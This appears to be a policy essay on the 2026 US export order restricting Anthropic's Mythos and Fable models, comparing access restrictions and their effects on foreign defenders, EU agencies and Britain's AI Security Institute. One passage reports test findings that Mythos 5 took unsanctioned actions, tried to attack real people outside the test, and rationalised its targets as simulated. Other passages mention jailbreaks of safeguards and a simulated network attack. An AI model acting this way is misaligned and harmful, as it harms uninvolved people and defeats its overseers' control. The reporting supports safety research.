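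A nationality ban would remove all 70 foreign attackers if none of them evaded it. Suppose 15 of the state hackers and 15 of the foreign criminals get back in through stolen or rented American accounts. The ban then stops 40 attackers and shuts out 599,930 harmless people, about 15,000 for each attacker it stops.

With an identity check, everyone, Americans included, has to provide identification and some evidence of their work. Suppose the check stops 25 American criminals, 30 foreign criminals and five state hackers, and wrongly turns away 5% of harmless users, or about 50,000 people. It would then shut out about 830 harmless people for each of the 60 attackers it stops.

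A capability limit leaves every account open but makes the model refuse the most dangerous tasks. If 15 state hackers and five criminals get round the refusals, the limit stops the other 80 attackers, but it also denies all 10,000 defenders the full tool. The company can restore full access to most defenders by vetting users. Suppose vetting wrongly rejects 5% of defenders and lets five more criminals through.

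| Measure | Attackers stopped, of 100 | Harmless users shut out | Defenders without the full tool, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | 40 | 599,930 | 6,000 |
| Identity check | 60 | 49,995 | 500 |
| Capability limit | 80 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Capability limit with vetted exceptions | 75 | 0 | 500 |

The last row resembles how Anthropic sells its Fable and Mythos models, although the numbers say nothing about its actual results.

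Different assumptions could change the ranking. If 95 of the attackers were foreign and few could get an American account, the ban would stop the most attackers. But the ranking would stay the same even if each state hacker did as much damage as ten criminals, because every measure in the example stops only five state hackers.

A ban on only the organisations that hostile states control does better than the general ban. Suppose all 20 state hackers are among these organisations' 10,000 users, so one in 500 is an attacker. If 15 of the hackers again get in by other routes, the narrower ban stops five attackers and shuts out 9,980 harmless people, or about 2,000 for each attacker stopped. A company could add this ban to an identity check without excluding the other 590,000 foreigners.

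The June 2026 order was much worse in practice than the nationality ban in the table. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans in time, so every harmless user lost access to the models.

### What foreign defenders lost

Anthropic had not named most of the foreign operators in Project Glasswing, so there is no public list of the power, water and health organisations that lost Mythos 5. South Korea is a partial exception. Shin (2026) reported in *US export controls on Mythos* that government agencies and companies there had only just joined when the order cut them off.

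Foreign partners again had to wait for access in September, this time without an export order. Mythos 5.1 was at first "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

Tests of Mythos suggest what these operators might have found. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) cites a US official who said the model found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an exercise in which a team plays the attacker. A regional water company with a small security staff probably has more flaws than those systems. In a British evaluation in April, an early version called Mythos Preview was the first model to complete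 a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A defender could run a similar attack on its own network to see which steps it fails to block.

Losing Fable 5 mattered less for this work than losing the Mythos models. The security expert Alex Stamos, who organised an open letter against the June order, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, but only the Mythos models could build such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Fable's users could partly make do with other models, but the Glasswing partners had a harder time replacing Mythos.

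Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI creates an imbalance because policy binds defenders but not attackers. That is true of criminals who already have a good substitute, but less true of those who would have used Fable 5, since the order took it away from them too. There is no public record of an attack that succeeded because a foreign operator had lost a model. The June shutdown lasted eighteen days, and organisations often take weeks to install a fix, so the longer wait for Mythos may have done more harm.

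### The EU's wait for Mythos

The European Union wanted access to Mythos partly to study what it meant for Europe's security. In the spring, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The invitation came at short notice, according to the privacy association IAPP. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its new enforcement powers began in August.

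Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). They still had to agree on terms, and heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that one issue was how much access the American company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It still didn't have Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

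The export order was in force for less than three weeks of those three months. Negotiations over terms and the slow return of Mythos to foreign partners probably account for much of the rest.

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for permission to study a threat to Europe's infrastructure. It wants the Commission's AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself. That would reduce Europe's reliance on developers' own tests, but the office would still need access to the models. The EU's AI Act covers models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

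### Foreign testers and researchers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had much better access at first. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing in April. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks) by the time of the shutdown. But Amazon's researchers found a narrower method within days, which shows that a model this capable can benefit from more testers.

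The order hindered safety work. As worded, it would have required AISI's foreign staff to get a licence even to check whether Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. Anthropic's own foreign researchers faced the same requirement for two weeks, until the Commerce Department exempted them. The order also covered doctoral students on visas at American universities, who might have reported further weaknesses, but not American criminals trying to exploit them.

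AISI's work after the order shows what Americans can lose under such a rule. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs over four days in July. The agents were based on models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, unconnected with the test, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

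American users of those models benefit from these findings as much as British users do. But the incident supports some caution about outside testing, because AISI's test gave a dangerous model a way to reach real people, though AISI identified no resulting harm.

About five weeks later, AISI began to lose early access to new models. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although it gave comparable American organisations access. Shortly before that report, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release. Later in September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold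 new AI models*, Kelly (2026) says the request covered the models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". Securing systems early is a legitimate safety aim, but it doesn't require keeping a model from a testing institute. AISI could look for dangerous behaviour while American agencies looked for flaws in their own networks. If British testing has to come second, either the launch is delayed or AISI reports any problems after the public has the model.

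The administration reversed the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode still showed that AISI could easily lose access that rested on goodwill. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, and could see foreign institutes that rely on early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, the United States can't easily replace the British tests with its own.

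### Whether safety claims lose credibility

A warning about danger is less convincing if whoever gives it would benefit even if the warning were false. This applies to governments that restrict rivals and to companies whose warnings about a powerful model also advertise it.

Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger behind an American order is real, and believes that Washington would issue the order nine times in ten if it were, and six times in ten for national advantage if it weren't. The order should raise the official's confidence only to 60%. If the order would hurt Americans so much that Washington would issue it only one time in ten without a real danger, confidence should rise to 90%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a restriction that hurts the country that imposes it is better evidence of danger.

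The June shutdown at first provided that kind of evidence, because Americans lost the models too. The government weakened that evidence two weeks later by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations alone. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that by September, British officials were worried about "protectionist" American developers. Foreigners also can't check whether a restriction follows from the evidence, because the standards described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) are classified.

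Anthropic gained publicity from its warnings about Mythos in April, but that does not make them false. Six days after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had nothing to sell, confirmed part of the company's claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones.

Supporters of restriction can also argue that delay allows time for safety work whether or not foreigners believe the reasons for it. Anthropic trained a new safeguard during the shutdown under the June order, and British scepticism about the order would not have made that safeguard weaker. But this argument holds only while the United States controls the model in question. When another country has an equally dangerous model, Washington will have to persuade that country's government to act, and officials there may remember how the Americans used earlier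 warnings.

### Whether exclusion helps less careful rivals

Excluded customers spend their money elsewhere, and their governments have a reason to pay for alternatives. Rival developers can use that money to improve faster. If their models have weaker safeguards, a rule meant to prevent misuse may eventually increase it.

Chinese open-weight models are the main concern, because they are only months behind and users can remove many of their safeguards. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that the American testing framework excludes open models. A customer who switches from Fable to a downloaded model may therefore be using one that neither the provider monitors nor the government has tested.

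Some rivals are no less careful. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the June episode strengthened the political case for European alternatives such as Mistral, which must follow the EU's AI rules. More money for Mistral would add a competitor without obviously lowering standards.

Nuclear history offers a precedent for excluding allies. Britain shared its early weapons research with the United States during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with all other countries. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed in 1958. The American law did not prevent Britain from getting a bomb, though it was not the only reason Britain built one, since some British leaders had wanted a national bomb anyway.

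The reply that delay gains time is stronger here, because exclusion can slow rivals as well as motivate them. Suppose better protection against distillation sets a rival back three months, while the extra customers and government money it gains from exclusion help it recover one month a year. The rival would need three years to get back to where it would have been otherwise. These figures are guesses, and the rival could recover much sooner if a large government responded with heavy spending.

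The safety benefit of a lead depends on how the leader uses the time. Since fixed flaws stay fixed, delaying a rival by even a few months can help a lot if defenders have the model during that period. Excluding foreign defenders wastes part of that time. Research into why models misbehave may take years, and a lead of a few months helps with that only if developers slow down to use what they learn. If they use the time to build a stronger model instead, the delay leads to more capability but little additional safety.

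### Keeping the two purposes apart

A government can make its safety reasons easier to believe by publishing its criteria for restrictions before it needs them. A useful rule would state which abilities trigger a restriction, how serious a safeguard failure has to be, and what a user must show to get access. The government could still keep the test questions secret so that attackers and developers couldn't prepare for them. In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, the security experts asked for rules that are based on scientific evaluations, give developers time to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

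Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the industry had no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners were working on one. Governments and independent researchers should have a say in that standard, because developers have an interest in rating their own failures as minor.

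The criteria could still mention a state when it creates the risk. A rule might exclude organisations that a government can force to hand over newly found flaws, and name the law that gives the government that power. An excluded company could then challenge the reasoning, and the rule would lapse if the law changed. If Washington also wanted to withhold a model to preserve its lead or gain leverage, it should say so in a separate decision, because a strong safety argument could otherwise make a weak strategic one seem more convincing.

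In an emergency, the simplest approach is to withdraw a faulty model from everyone for a short, fixed period. Officials who wanted to restore access by nationality would have to explain why an American bank could use the model safely and a Canadian bank with the same protections couldn't.

Allied testers need a standing exemption from such orders. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes recent work that offers a model for this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that the British and American institutes had both evaluated their safeguards. Under a formal agreement, the institutes could test at the same time, share urgent findings and follow the same security rules, including tight limits on internet access. They wouldn't need copies of the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute says it already has cooperation agreements with Australia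 and Germany, so some results could reach countries that have no access of their own.

Britain has also not ruled out requiring tests before release by law. A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it couldn't make an American company submit a model it didn't plan to sell there. An agreement with the United States would cover more models, although either government could withdraw from it.

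Foreign infrastructure operators need different terms from testers. A power company that uses Mythos to examine its network produces a list of its own weak points, which it may not want an American company or agency to see. To protect that list without weakening the checks on misuse, it could run the model through a European data centre under an agreement that limits who may read the results but still lets the provider watch for signs of an attack on someone else's network.
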